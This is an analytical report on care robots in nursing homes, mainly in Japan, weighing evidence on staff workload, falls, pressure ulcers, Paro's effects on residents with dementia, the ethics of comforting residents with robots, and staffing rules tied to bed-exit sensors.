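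All 18 workers in the Muscle Suit home agreed at least somewhat that it reduced their physical burden, and 61% said the same of their mental burden. HAL's ratings were lower, at about 67% and 50%, and came from a team of only seven. These homes are not typical, as Kato and colleagues cite a survey of Japanese care facilities that found more than half of such robots were not being used effectively. The study has no measurements from before the robots arrived, so it can't show whether transfers took longer than before. It does show that setup time need not prevent a home from using a robot if the home plans its morning around it.

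### What monitoring robots did to the working day

A study from Kanagawa, Sakura's prefecture, comes closest to measuring a whole working day. In *令和６年度介護ロボット実用化促進事業委託における集計及び分析業務*, Kanagawa University of Human Services (2025) analysed records that staff kept for about a month before their homes introduced new devices and about six weeks afterwards.

With monitoring devices, average direct care time fell from 555 minutes to 500, and indirect work, such as keeping records, fell from 886 to 776. These totals must cover more than one shift. Breaks grew by 67 minutes. The university's statistical analysis, which compared the same workers before and after, found that direct care fell by only 4.4 minutes and indirect work by 9.2, and that the increase in breaks could have been due to chance. Both kinds of work fell in both sets of figures, but the size of the saving is uncertain.

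The fall in direct care is evidence against the idea that robots free staff for "human touch", since direct care should have risen or at least stayed the same if care workers had spent the saved time with residents. If anything, the time went to rest. That could still be good for everyone, though it is a different benefit from the one Lee and colleagues describe. The staff may have needed the rest, and the lost minutes may have been unnecessary checks on people who were asleep.

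Night-time work may have changed form, with fewer regular rounds and more visits to residents who were getting up or needed the toilet, but the figures are too uncertain to rule out chance. Staff did not walk any less. Their score on a stress questionnaire fell slightly, from 8.6 to 7.9, and the change remained significant after adjusting for age, experience and sex.

With transfer devices, by contrast, average back pain fell from 2.6 to 2.2 on a five-point scale, while the stress score rose from 6.3 to 6.8. The rise in stress could easily be due to chance, but it would fit the complaints in Okayama about devices that reduced the strain on workers' backs but were frustrating to use.

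The study had no comparison group, so a quieter season, a new manager or the experience of keeping records could have produced some of the changes. The homes had also volunteered for a programme that gave them outside support, which most buyers would not have.

### The tasks that disappear and the tasks that replace them

*Caregivers' use of robots and their effect on work environment* (Persson, Redmalm and Iversen, 2021) reviewed 27 papers published between 2000 and 2020. It concluded that robots can improve the quality of care workers' jobs but rarely save time, and can increase the workload.

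Persson's *Arbetsmiljö i den robotiserade demensvården*, the final report of the Swedish project behind the review, describes seven parts of working life that robots affect: working time, job satisfaction, physical strain, ethical dilemmas, emotional strain, violence from residents, and professional identity. Robots can improve or worsen most of them. For example, a robot that calms an agitated resident can make the resident less likely to hit a care worker, but colleagues may also argue over whether to use it.

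Whether a robot reduces staff work depends largely on what staff use it for. A robot that takes over a task, such as lifting, can reduce their workload, but using one to do something extra with a resident, such as talking about a pet the person once owned, tends to increase it. Good care may require this extra work, so the added time is not necessarily a failure. It becomes one when a home buys the robot to save time and plans its staffing accordingly.

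The extra work of using a robotic pet can take considerable skill. For *Working with Robotic Animals in Dementia Care*, Persson, Ferm and colleagues visited five Swedish care homes, interviewed 44 staff and filmed some of them at work. A care worker who introduced a robotic animal successfully would switch it on before reaching the resident, carry it visibly in their arms, approach slowly and stroke it so that it made a sound. This gave the resident time to recognise both of them and understand what was about to happen. An animal that appeared suddenly could startle someone with dementia. The researchers treat introducing the animal well as a matter of caregivers' competence, which includes bodily, social and ethical skills that would not appear in a product's list of functions.

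The table brings together the work that different devices remove and create, including examples from Sakura and Okayama.

| Device | Work or strain that can fall | Work that can appear |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer robots | Heavy lifting, back pain | Fetching or putting on the device, positioning the resident, charging it, sharing it with colleagues |
| Monitoring robots | Routine checks, worry about unseen falls | Answering alerts, adjusting settings, dealing with network faults |
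| Communication robots and robotic pets | Calming or entertaining residents | Introducing the robot, interpreting reactions to it, repeating its words, cleaning it, limiting its use |
| Feeding and toileting aids | Bending and holding | Setting up the device, waiting for it, checking the result |

Few care homes record the time staff spend finding a charger or persuading a resident that a robotic seal is friendly, so estimates of the time a robot saves tend to be too high unless someone also looks for the work it adds.

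### Whose workload?

Managers are more positive about robots than the care workers who use them. In January 2020, Eggleston and colleagues asked more than 700 nursing-home managers whether robots helped care workers. Over 85% agreed that transfer robots reduced physical burden, and 72% agreed that monitoring robots relieved mental stress. In a separate government survey they cite, only 42% of workers who had used monitoring robots said the robots reduced psychological burden, and 32% said they reduced visits to residents' rooms. The questions differed, since managers judged a general statement and workers described their own experience. But the gap is large, and managers also supplied the answers about retention.

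Studies of staff are less favourable still. *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Robots in Long-Term Care Homes* (Wong, Hung and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 33 articles on the barriers that care-home staff see to using robots. Staff found the robots technically complicated, doubted their usefulness and lacked the time and resources to use them. Because the review looked specifically for barriers, it doesn't show that most staff dislike robots, but it helps explain how a manager can report a success that night staff haven't noticed.

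The type of device explains more of the disagreement. Monitoring robots, which Sakura did not try, had the strongest link with staffing in the later surveys, and many of the studies that Persson and colleagues reviewed date from before bed sensors became common in Japan. Sensors seem to save staff a modest amount of time and stress. Transfer robots seem to reduce strain but take more time, at least until a home has reorganised its routines. Robotic pets and humanoids mostly add work, which may or may not be worth doing.

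A robot's effect on staff can also change over time, for better or worse. The Korean caregivers sped up within three attempts, and the homes that Kato and colleagues studied had two years to find a routine that worked. Persson describes a study in which staff welcomed a lifting robot because it reduced the physical strain on them, but turned against it later when they began to worry about residents' safety and the loss of physical contact. A six-week trial like Sakura's could miss either kind of change.

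A hypothetical home could produce all of these results at once. It installs bed sensors, which save the night worker 40 minutes of rounds. It also buys a lift for its four heaviest residents, which adds ten minutes to each of their morning transfers. Total working time is unchanged, but 40 minutes of it has moved from the night to the busiest part of the day. The night worker is less tired, and the morning staff have less back pain but are running late for breakfast. The manager could report that robots have eased the burden on staff, an ethnographer observing the morning shift could report that they have made it worse, and both would be right. The home might solve the problem by moving some paid hours from the night to the morning, if the staffing rules and the workers allowed it.

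## Are residents better off, and by which measure?

A care home can keep its staff longer and still leave its residents lonely, bored or stuck in bed. Whether robots appear to help residents can depend on which outcome is measured. Injuries are among the easiest to count.

### Bed sores, restraints and falls

Lee and colleagues surveyed nursing homes in 2020 and 2022 about quality of care as well as staffing. As homes added robots, they had fewer cases of pressure ulcers, which are sores caused by staying in one position too long. They also made less use of restraints, which keep residents from moving freely. Monitoring robots had the strongest link with both improvements. However, the economists report in their brief for the Cato Institute that mobility robots were associated with more falls.

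The brief doesn't give the size of any of these changes. ITIF's summary of the research gives two figures, 26% fewer pressure ulcers and 7% fewer falls at night, but not how many robots a home had to add to achieve them or how common ulcers were beforehand. If four residents in a home of 80 had ulcers, a 26% reduction would mean about one fewer resident with ulcers.

ITIF concludes that care "improved immensely", which is more than the study can support, because the results are correlations from the 265 homes that answered both surveys. *New Study Reveals Using Robots in Nursing Homes Correlates with Higher Employee Retention*, in the trade magazine I Advance Senior Care, reports that the researchers call for more work because the sample is small.

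The economists suggest that part of the improvement came through staffing. Employees who stay longer know what each resident needs, and lower turnover leaves fewer gaps in the service. The sensors may have reduced restraints more directly, because a night worker whose phone rings when a resident gets up has less reason to restrain that resident. But a home's new manager might also have decided both to buy sensors and to use fewer restraints.

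Fewer falls at night and more falls with mobility robots can both be true, because bed sensors are used mostly at night, while residents probably walk, bathe and exercise mainly during the day.

### How a home can have too few falls

The economists think the extra falls may have happened because vulnerable residents were using new technology to become more mobile. Mobility robots also include toileting and bathing aids, so some of the falls may have been unrelated to walking. But if the explanation is right, the falls were a side effect of the robots making residents more mobile, as intended.

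A home judged only on falls would do best by keeping residents in bed. In an example with invented numbers, a home with 50 residents can choose between three routines.

| Routine | Hours walked a year | Falls a year | Falls per 1,000 hours walked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents spend most of the day in bed | 1,000 | 20 | 20 |
| Residents walk when a care worker is free to help | 5,000 | 60 | 12 |
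| Residents also walk with mobility robots | 8,000 | 120 | 15 |

Bed rest wins if the home counts falls, and the robots win if it counts hours walked. If it divides one by the other, the best routine is walking with a care worker. To use both measures at once, the home could calculate

score = hours walked − *w* × falls

where *w* is the number of hours of walking that it would give up to prevent one fall. Getting residents out of bed to walk with care workers adds 4,000 hours and 40 falls, or 100 hours for each extra fall. Adding robots brings another 3,000 hours and 60 falls, or 50 hours for each extra fall. The robots therefore win if *w* is below 50, walking with care workers wins if it is between 50 and 100, and bed rest wins if it is above 100.

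To choose *w*, the home has to decide how bad a fall is, and injuries from falls range from a bruise to a broken hip. Suppose one fall in 20 breaks a bone. The robots would then give each resident about ten more minutes of walking a day, but the home would have three more fractures a year. Some people would accept that exchange and others would find it appalling.

The total also doesn't show who gains and who loses, so many residents' pleasant walks can mask one resident's broken hip. A resident who has walked every day of her life might choose a low *w* for herself, while a manager who has to phone the family after an accident might choose a high one for everybody. A single *w* for the whole building would restrain some residents too much and expose others to risks they don't want. The home could avoid some of this by asking each resident, or someone who knows them well, how much risk is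 acceptable.

If a care home counted pressure ulcers as well as falls, it would have less reason to keep residents in bed, because people get sores from lying still. But a home could turn its residents every few hours, record few ulcers and few falls, and still never take anyone outside. To notice this, it would also need to measure how much residents move.

One measure is "life space", the range of places a person goes. *A rise-assisting robot extends life space and improves facial expressions of nursing home residents* (Kato, Yoshimi and colleagues, 2022) used it to study three residents with severe care needs. Staff used Resyone, a bed that turns into a wheelchair, to take them to more places in and around their nursing home. The researchers compared the two weeks before the change with the four weeks after it.

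The residents' life space grew and their facial expressions improved, but the study had only three residents and no comparison group, so it can only suggest what is possible. The home had also decided to take these residents out more, so the gains can't be attributed to the robot alone. The Resyone study also shows why the choice of movement measure matters. A resident who rides to the garden in a wheelchair has a larger life space without having walked, so the result offers little guidance on how to weigh walking against falls.

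*Robotic Care Equipment Improves Communication between Care Recipient and Caregiver in a Nursing Home*, a case study that tracked where a caregiver looked while talking to a resident, describes earlier work by the same team on transfer equipment. With long-term use, caregivers spoke to the resident more often and both smiled more. Sakura's staff had expected a lifting robot to make care colder, but these observations suggest that it need not. A home could also track conversation and smiling when it assesses transfers, along with their duration and the load on the caregiver's back.

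### What Paro adds to a soft toy

Smiles matter more to the case for Paro, the robotic seal, because its main purpose is to comfort people. Early trials were tiny. One from 2013, included in the meta-analysis *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia*, had nine people in each group. Quality of life and pleasure increased with Paro, but so did wandering, and whether that was a harm depends on the same judgement about movement and risk.

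Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms*, ran a much larger trial, with 415 residents of 28 care homes in and around Brisbane, Australia. All had dementia. The researchers randomly assigned whole homes to one of three groups, so that residents would not come across another group's treatment:

- 138 residents received Paro
- 140 received a Paro with its robotic features disabled, so that it was simply a soft toy
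- 137 received their usual care

Three afternoons a week for ten weeks, a research assistant handed the seal to each resident in the first two groups, read out a short introduction and left them alone with it for 15 minutes. Other studies had used someone to encourage interaction, which made it hard to tell whether residents were responding to the robot or to the person.

Researchers filmed each resident for 15 minutes before a session and 15 minutes during it, then measured how long the resident showed pleasure, agitation and other reactions. They filmed residents in usual care for an ordinary half-hour of the afternoon. The table gives the results over the ten weeks as effect sizes, meaning the difference between two groups divided by the typical spread of scores. Moyle and colleagues treat 0.2 as small, 0.6 as medium and 0.8 as large.

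| Outcome | Paro compared with switched-off Paro | Paro compared with usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at the seal | 0.61 more | Not applicable |
| Talking (positive verbal engagement) | 0.29 more | Not applicable |
| Pleasure | No significant difference | 0.20 more |
| Neutral expression | No significant difference | 0.18 less |
| Agitation on video | No significant difference | 0.12 less |
| Agitation as rated by staff | No significant difference | No significant difference |

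If scores followed a bell curve, an effect of 0.12 would mean that a random resident with Paro did better than a random resident with usual care about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if Paro had no effect. For looking at the seal, the figure would be about 67%.

The robotic features clearly attracted attention, but over the whole trial they did not make residents measurably happier or calmer than the switched-off seal did. In week 1, Paro produced more pleasure than the switched-off version (an effect of 0.59), but by week 5 the difference was no longer significant. Compared with usual care, Paro's effect on pleasure fell from 0.78 in week 1 to 0.60 in week 5 and 0.35 in week 10. A six-week trial that began with an excited first session could easily give too favourable an impression.

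Residents with Paro also showed more anger than those receiving usual care in weeks 1 and 5, with effects of 0.20 and 0.26. The researchers reviewed the videos and found that a small group accounted for the difference and that their anger was not directed at the seal. They were angry because Paro had interrupted what they were doing, because other residents kept handling it, or because someone took it away. Anger at losing the seal may be a sign that a resident liked it, but it would be scored as a failure if angry minutes were simply counted.

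The videos and the staff questionnaires gave different results for agitation. One reason may be missing data, since many care workers did not complete the forms and the published average changes cover only 209 of the 415 residents. The videos also covered just the minutes with the seal, while the questionnaires covered the previous two weeks. A resident could be calmer while stroking Paro and still be as agitated as before at bedtime, so both results could be right. Fifteen calmer minutes are still worth having for a resident, but they may not be enough for a home that hopes to use less sedative medication.

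Moyle and colleagues conclude that homes with limited resources could use a soft toy, and that Paro should not replace time with staff. The first recommendation goes slightly beyond the evidence. Their "toy" was a real Paro, with the same fur and the weight of a newborn baby, and a cheap stuffed animal might not work as well. The researchers also left residents alone with Paro, so they did not test what a skilled care worker could do with its movements and sounds.

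The residents who most need calming may benefit least. *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people*, a review, describes an analysis of a ten-week Paro programme in which people with milder dementia and less agitation benefited more. The researchers recommended restricting Paro to people with low to moderate agitation.

### A later trial in Japanese group homes

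*A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* (Inoue, Kono and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more time with Paro made a difference in six Japanese group homes. For a month, staff put the seal on a table in the shared living room for an hour, either once or three times a week. Four or five residents shared each robot. If they divided the time equally, each resident in the three-times-a-week group would have had 36 to 45 minutes a week, about the same as in the Australian trial.

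Care workers rated 12 kinds of symptom in residents, such as anxiety and aggression, for severity and for the burden on themselves. Compared with one session a week with the robot, three sessions reduced the burden by 3.3 points out of 60, with a plausible range of 0.3 to 6.3. Severity fell by 2.0 points out of 36, but this could have been due to chance. So only the benefit to care workers was clear, although the robot is meant to comfort residents.

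The trial had several other weaknesses. It ended early because of Covid-19, with 85 residents in the final analysis instead of the planned 147. It had no group without Paro. Average burden scores at the start were 9.5 in the once-weekly group and 5.8 in the other. The therapists who oversaw the ratings did not know which group a home was in, but the care workers who supplied them must have known how often they brought out the seal. One of the researchers works at the institute that developed Paro. The result may still be right, but it is weaker evidence than the Australian comparison with a switched-off seal.

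### Loneliness

A resident can become calmer without feeling less lonely. The review *Increasing efficiency and well-being?* identifies two studies in which Paro reduced loneliness. One of them, a 2013 trial in New Zealand, compared 17 people who had Paro sessions with 17 who did crafts, watched films or played bingo. *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia* lists the same trial as showing slight decreases in loneliness and depression, but no main effect on quality of life. Bingo is a reasonable comparison because it also offers company, but 34 people are too few to establish whether Paro reduces loneliness.

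ElliQ, a talking tabletop device used in New York, and Hyodol, the South Korean doll, are companion devices for older people who may spend most of the day alone at home. A trial of 15-minute sessions with a robot seal in a care home can't show whether these devices work. Nor can a survey by the supplier or the agency that hands them out, unless it includes people without the device.

Suppose an agency gives a companion device to 100 lonely people. A year later, 60 of them still use it and answer a survey, and 48 say they feel less lonely. The agency could truthfully report that 80% of respondents felt less lonely, but those 48 people are 48% of everyone who received a device. Some of them would have felt better anyway, for example because they applied soon after a bereavement. If 30 out of 100 similar people without the device also became less lonely, and none of the other 40 recipients did,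 the device helped about 18 people.

A controlled study could give half the applicants the device at once and the other half a year later. The study would be even better if the second group received as many visits and phone calls as the first, because the person who sets up a companion device also provides company.

### Who decides whether a resident is happier?

Staff at Sakura saw Ito's attachment to Paro as a problem and limited her time with it. In the interview study *Determinants of implementing of pet robots in nursing homes for dementia care*, a health professional described a resident who "won't let go" of a robotic cat, but that home responded by trying to get more cats. Many people in the study thought each resident should have their own robot, just as people have their own pets.

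Staff see residents every day and can notice changes that a researcher with a camera would miss. But they also have an interest in the answer, because a quiet resident is less work, and "calm" can describe someone who is content or someone who has given up. Managers have less contact with residents and mostly see records of falls, ulcers and complaints. Families often decide whether a resident takes part, as in the Japanese trial, where relatives or guardians signed the consent forms. They may know what the resident liked ten years ago, but dementia can change what a person enjoys.

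Residents can sometimes answer for themselves. Some with mild dementia can fill in a loneliness questionnaire, and many others can still accept an object or push it away. In the Australian trial, residents had to agree verbally before every session. Those in the Paro group took part in an average of 25.8 out of 30 sessions, and those given the switched-off seal took part in 24.1. Illness may have caused some of the missed sessions, so attendance doesn't exactly measure willingness, but these averages suggest that most residents were willing to have either version. A home could easily keep the same attendance record.

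It would also have to record refusals. Inoue and colleagues excluded people who disliked animals, plush toys or Paro itself, so their results apply only to people who already seemed willing to use the robot. A home that puts Paro in a shared room exposes everyone to it, including residents the study would have excluded.

### Is the comfort a deception?

Some critics would object to Paro even if every resident smiled at it. Robert Sparrow and Linda Sparrow argued in 2006 that robots cannot provide the care and companionship older people need, because a machine doesn't care about anyone. In their view, people want others to love them and look after them, and a convincing illusion is not a substitute. On this view, someone who takes comfort from Paro because she believes it loves her has been deceived, and her pleasure doesn't make the deception acceptable. Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey later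 listed deceiving older people and treating them like children among the main risks of robot care, though they also thought robots could bring real benefits.

This dispute is partly about what to measure. If the critics are right that pleasure is the wrong measure, higher pleasure scores would not refute them.

The objection has been influential. Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care*, reviewed 248 publications and found that most ethical issues raised both hopes and worries, but discussion of deception leaned towards worry. Some writers use "deception" in a way that already assumes wrongdoing. Others worry mainly about robots that look like people or animals, particularly when the user has dementia and may not be able to tell the difference.

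One reply is that people can enjoy a robot without being fooled. Petra, the resident in Felding's Danish study, treated a robotic dog as a living animal one moment and as a doll the next. Adults also cry at films without believing anyone has died. The Australian results offer some support, since a seal that didn't move or make a sound gave about as much pleasure over ten weeks as one that responded to touch. Much of the comfort may therefore come from holding something soft and heavy rather than from a machine's imitation of affection. This doesn't refute the critics, because a resident with severe dementia might believe a motionless toy is alive too.

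Another reply is that residents' own enjoyment and choices should count, even if other people find them undignified. Taking a robot away from someone who loves it, to protect her from a false belief, puts a high value on a truth she may not be able to retain, and she will certainly feel the loss. Respect for choice is limited here because a person who thinks the seal is alive has not exactly chosen to spend her afternoon with a robot. But she has still chosen to spend it with the seal, and staff can take that choice seriously without pretending it is a real animal.

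Leineweber and colleagues quote another defence of the robots, made during the pandemic, that many older people would otherwise have had no company, so the robots were not depriving them of any. This is persuasive in an emergency, but much less so if a home or a government buys companion robots and then cuts visits, because the robots have then helped to create the loneliness they are supposed to relieve. To check for this, a home would have to count human visits before and after the robots arrive, as well as smiles during a session.

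The charge of deception is also stronger against robots that talk. Paro squeaks when someone strokes it, and the person can interpret the sound however they like. A talking companion can tell a widow that it missed her while she was out, which is a false statement that someone decided to let the machine make.

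## Who supervises the robot, and what does it supervise?

A bed sensor influences when a care worker enters a resident's room at night. Most services that adopt monitoring devices like this also keep using them. In the health ministry's late-2025 survey, 97.7% of the 2,769 services that had brought them in still used them, compared with about 80% for transfer robots and for communication robots. These figures may be slightly high, because the ministry deliberately sampled extra services that received payments for using technology.

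### One alert at 2 a.m.

Suppose one care worker is looking after 20 residents at night, which is not unusual. According to the survey's full report, 783 services had 20 to 25 residents per worker at night, and 367 had more. At 2 a.m. a woman who has fallen before sits up in bed. The table shows how the alert gets from her mattress to the worker.

| Step | What can go wrong | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|
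| The sensor detects movement | Someone has unplugged it, or it doesn't work with her mattress | Whoever makes the next round |
| Software classes the movement as sitting up | It mistakes turning over for sitting up | The worker, on reaching the room |
| | It mistakes sitting up for turning over | Nobody, unless she falls or calls out |
| An alert reaches the worker's phone | The Wi-Fi fails or the battery is flat | A worker who wonders why the phone is so quiet |
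| The worker decides whether to go | Two alerts arrive together, or the last five were false | The resident who is waiting |

Workers notice false alarms and complain about them because they have to walk down the corridor to check each one. When a sensor misses someone, there is no alert to complain about. A home that adjusts its sensors in response to complaints will tend to make them less sensitive, which means fewer false alarms but more missed events. Network faults can be just as hard to spot. Software can warn staff that a sensor has stopped reporting, but the warning won't arrive if it depends on the same Wi-Fi that failed.

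Such problems are fairly common. In the health ministry's 2018 survey, 26.3% of 1,262 homes with care robots had had an accident or near miss involving one. Among these 332 homes, 36.4% named staff operating errors as a cause, 29.5% named malfunctions, 13.3% named Wi-Fi or similar faults, and 19.3% said that staff had trusted the device too much. The figures cover every type of robot, although 70.8% of the homes had monitoring devices. They count homes rather than alerts, so a false-alarm rate can't be calculated from them.

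Sensors may still prevent more accidents than they cause. In the same survey, 737 homes had monitoring devices as their only robots. Of these, 40.4% recorded fewer accidents and near misses per month after introducing the devices, and 8.8% recorded more. Some of the improvement could be an artefact, since staff see fewer near misses when they enter rooms less often. But sensors may also reveal near misses that staff would otherwise not have known about.

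False alarms can also delay help for someone who needs it. In a hypothetical example, one worker looks after 20 residents, each of whom has a sensor that sets off three alerts in an eight-hour night. If each visit takes four minutes, the worker spends four hours, half the night, answering alerts. If alerts come at random times, half of them arrive while the worker is already with another resident.

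| Workers on duty | Alerts per resident | Share of alerts that arrive while the worker is busy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 50% |
| 2 | 3 | 75% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 37.5% |

Workers who covered for each other could reduce all three figures. The last row shows how technology could make up for a missing colleague. If better software halved the number of alerts without missing anyone who needed help, residents would wait less with two workers than they did with three. But a home could also halve its alerts by making its sensors less sensitive, and no one could tell from the alert log alone which it had done.

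### What an unneeded visit used to find

Only about a third of the workers in an earlier government survey said they visited rooms less, although fewer visits are part of the appeal of monitoring robots. Managers report larger changes to the routine. Among 2,705 services using monitoring devices in late 2025, 40.4% had replaced regular night rounds with visits based on each resident's condition, 35.8% made rounds less often, and 20.8% limited them to certain residents or areas. A quarter had not changed their rounds, and only 3.3% had reduced the number of staff on duty at night.

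A worker on a round may find a resident safely in bed but feverish, lying on wet sheets, or awake and frightened. The worker may also pick up a blanket from the floor before she trips over it. A sensor that detects whether someone is getting up misses all of this. Judged by the sensor's data, the visit was unnecessary because she hadn't tried to leave her bed.

Rounds also limit the harm from a faulty sensor. If workers look into every room every two hours and a fall sets off no alert, the resident will lie on the floor for an hour on average. With rounds every four hours, the average is two hours, and with no rounds she may lie there until morning.

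Rounds also have drawbacks. Opening a door or shining a torch can wake someone who was sleeping well, and residents may dislike having a stranger walk in. Sensors can also give staff information that a quick look every few hours would not. A sensible compromise might be to keep one round a night and write down anything the sensors missed. After a few months the home would have a rough idea of how often its sensors fail, which it can't learn from a log of the alerts they sent.

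### An alarm in place of a bed rail

Japanese care rules allow homes to physically restrain residents only in an emergency, and a bed-exit alert gives a worker less reason to put rails around the bed of a resident who might fall.

When she gets up, the same alert can give her more freedom or keep her in bed, depending on how the worker responds. If the worker walks with her to the toilet, she has more freedom than the rails would have allowed. If the worker arrives within seconds every time and tells her to lie down again, she is confined almost as effectively as before. A worker with three other alerts waiting is more likely to tell her to lie down because it is quicker, so understaffing can turn an alarm into a restraint without anyone intending it.

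Residents' reported feelings suggest that monitoring can both reduce staff interference and make residents feel watched. The 2018 survey asked how 1,910 residents felt about their monitoring devices. It reported that 13.4% felt staff interfered with them or stopped them less, and 14.0% disliked the feeling of being watched. More residents felt that they fell less often (37.1%) or were reassured that help would come quickly in an emergency (28.6%). But the answer for 36.8% was "don't know", and the homes handed out and collected the forms, which may have discouraged complaints.

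A home could find out which effect its alarms have by recording what the worker did after each alert. The record would need to separate "walked to the toilet" and "sat and talked" from "returned to bed". Restraint statistics would not show this difference, because a home can stop using bed rails and still keep people in bed.

Privacy creates a similar problem. A geriatric health facility with sensors in every bed told the ministry's researchers that some residents set off alerts so often that staff had to keep visiting them. It used a subsidy to add some devices with cameras, so that staff could see what was happening in the room. A camera can spare a resident a visit that would have woken her, but it can also show her half dressed on a worker's phone. Even a sensor without a camera can keep a record of when someone sleeps and gets up. Of the services with monitoring devices in 2025, 48.6%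 said they bought them partly to collect data on residents.

Homes did not always ask residents first. In 2018, 26.0% of 893 homes with monitoring devices said they checked what the resident wanted, compared with 54.9% of homes with free-standing transfer robots. This may be partly because a transfer robot is hard to use on someone who refuses to cooperate, while a sensor under the mattress works even if the resident doesn't know it is there.

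### When a sensor counts as part of a worker

Japan had been adjusting its staffing rules to account for sensors for several years before 2024. Nursing homes can claim a bonus for having one more night worker than the legal minimum. From 2018, a home with monitoring devices for at least 15% of residents could claim it with 0.9 of an extra worker. In 2021 the government lowered the threshold to 10% and let homes that monitored every resident claim the bonus with 0.6 of an extra worker, so full monitoring counted as 0.4 of a night worker toward the bonus.

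In the ministry's 2022 survey, only 4.6% of special nursing homes claimed the bonus under the 0.9 rule and 1.2% under the 0.6 rule. Another 2021 change relaxed the minimum night staffing itself, and 2.1% of these homes used it.

The 2024 revision of care payments went further. It required residential and short-stay services to set up a productivity committee within three years. It also created a monthly payment for services that use technology and keep trying to improve how they work, and allowed some facilities to operate with fewer staff. The table shows how many services had taken up each measure.

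| Measure | Main condition | Take-up |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity committee | Compulsory for residential and short-stay services | 75.0% in late 2025 |
| Lower payment, about 100 yen per resident a month | At least one type of technology, and yearly reports | 31.9% of special nursing homes in August 2025 |
| Higher payment, about 1,000 yen per resident a month | Monitoring for every resident, radios or similar for all staff, care-record software and evidence of results | 2.8% of special nursing homes in August 2025 |
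| Relaxed staffing ratio | Several technologies, and evidence on safety, quality and staff burden | 27 facilities by mid-January 2026 |

The relaxed ratio applies only to "specified facilities", most of which are private care homes. These facilities normally need one care worker or nurse for every three residents, and the relaxed ratio lowers this to 0.9. A facility with 60 residents could therefore employ the equivalent of 18 full-time staff instead of 20. About 6,100 specified facilities were operating in 2025, and fewer than one in 200 used the relaxed ratio.

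The higher payment is small compared with the cost of the equipment. Half the monitoring devices in the 2025 survey cost 150,000 yen or less each. At 150,000 yen each, sensors for 80 residents would cost 12 million yen. The payment would bring in 960,000 yen a year, so it would take more than 12 years to cover the sensors, without counting the radios or the software. Of the 2,445 services on the lower payment, 61.6% said that providing a monitoring device for every resident would be difficult, and 37.8% said that the work involved was too much for the money.

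One geriatric health facility also questioned whether every bed needs a sensor. A resident who sleeps soundly and can walk safely may gain little from one. The payment depends on coverage because officials can check it easily, so a home that wants the money has a reason to monitor residents who don't need it.

### What the ministry learned from the new payments

The ministry asked 3,162 services that received either payment what effects they had noticed. The most common answer was less physical and mental strain on staff (61.2%). Nearly half said it had become easier to know how residents were at night. Services reported benefits to residents less often. 32.1% said the quality of care had improved, 22.3% reported fewer accidents and near misses, and 19.0% said residents slept better.

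Many respondents who didn't report fewer accidents probably saw no change rather than an increase. But the survey could hardly have detected more accidents or worse care, because every answer it listed except "other" was a benefit. And the ministry addressed its questionnaire to managers, who may not know what night staff think of the alarms.

Data that services file with the ministry each year are more concrete. Staff in services on the higher payment worked an average of 3.96 hours of overtime a month and took 10.26 days of paid leave a year. Staff in services on the lower payment worked 4.78 hours of overtime and took 9.56 days of leave. A national survey of care work found 6.80 hours and 7.80 days. The payments or the technology did not necessarily cause these differences, since well-run homes may be more likely to qualify for the payments.

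The evidence on the relaxed ratio is much weaker. In the eight facilities with figures, staff worked only 1.33 hours of overtime a month and took 12.93 days of leave, which suggests that the facilities didn't simply make the remaining staff work longer. But the sample is very small, and the ministry's summary gives no figures for falls, injuries or waiting times there. The ministry had planned to check whether the exception reduced residents' safety or the quality of their care, which overtime figures don't measure.

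The committees have had mixed results. Among the 4,335 services of all kinds that had one, 49.3% said it had helped them identify problems raised by staff, while 13.1% had noticed no effect. The most common reason for not having a committee was that staff already had too much work. One facility on the higher payment had opened its committee to frontline staff, but some were too busy to attend.

### Fewer people to check the machine

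A monitoring robot depends on staff to notice its mistakes. If a home uses the robot to justify having fewer staff, fewer people are left to notice them. The danger is greatest when the sensors seem to be working well, because managers are then most likely to cut the rounds and shifts that would reveal a problem.

The government requires a facility that wants the relaxed staffing ratio to first try out its technology and new division of work for at least three months at the normal ratio. A committee that includes frontline workers must confirm from data that safety and quality have not declined and that the burden on staff has fallen, and the facility must submit these data to the local authority. These requirements seem to deter many facilities from applying. Among 479 specified facilities that had not applied, 39.0% said it was difficult to use several technologies, and 27.3% said it was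 difficult to demonstrate the effects on quality and staff burden.

There is also a good case for allowing the exception. As the shortage of care workers grows, a facility that cannot fill its vacancies may have to turn people away or ask exhausted staff to work more shifts. One facility with the relaxed ratio used to run 16-hour night shifts. It added eight-hour ones, which let staff get some sleep during the night, and hopes to move entirely to the shorter shifts. Tired workers also supervise machines poorly, so two rested people might supervise sensors better than three who have been awake since the previous morning.

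But the same facility found it hard to draw up rotas with few people while allowing for anxiety about night shifts. Interviewers also heard that staff had reacted negatively and that winning them over took effort. These workers have reason to worry. Even if a trial shows that sensors save an hour on an average night, that doesn't help staff on a night when two residents fall, the Wi-Fi fails, and it is too late for a manager to hire another worker.

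Many managers seem to share the workers' reluctance. Of the facilities that had not applied, 38.2% said they had no intention of staffing at the lower ratio, and only 6.5% were considering an application.

The safeguards also rely heavily on the organisation that saves on wages. It chooses the devices, collects the data and runs the committee, and a care worker on the committee may hesitate to contradict their manager. Money matters to some homes. In the 2022 survey, more than 30% of the small community-based nursing homes that used the earlier relaxed night rules reported better finances, the effect they named most often. Better finances need not harm residents, since a home could spend the money on wages or repairs. But the local authority could check homes more effectively if it also asked how long residents waited after alerts and how many falls staff discovered without an alert.

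So far, the loss of rounds is a bigger concern than staffing cuts because it is far more common. A home can change its rounds without running a three-month trial or applying to the local authority. It can therefore weaken its main check on the sensors while keeping the same number of people on duty.

### Who can switch it off, and who answers for a missed alert?

The worker on duty can usually silence a phone or unplug a sensor. Changing the settings is harder, and care workers in Okayama's loan scheme said only some of them knew how. A worker who can't make a sensor less sensitive for one restless resident may turn it off. This is reasonable if the worker looks in on the resident instead, but dangerous if the next shift assumes the sensor is still on. A home therefore needs a rule for how long staff can silence a device, whom they must tell, and who will check on the resident in the meantime.

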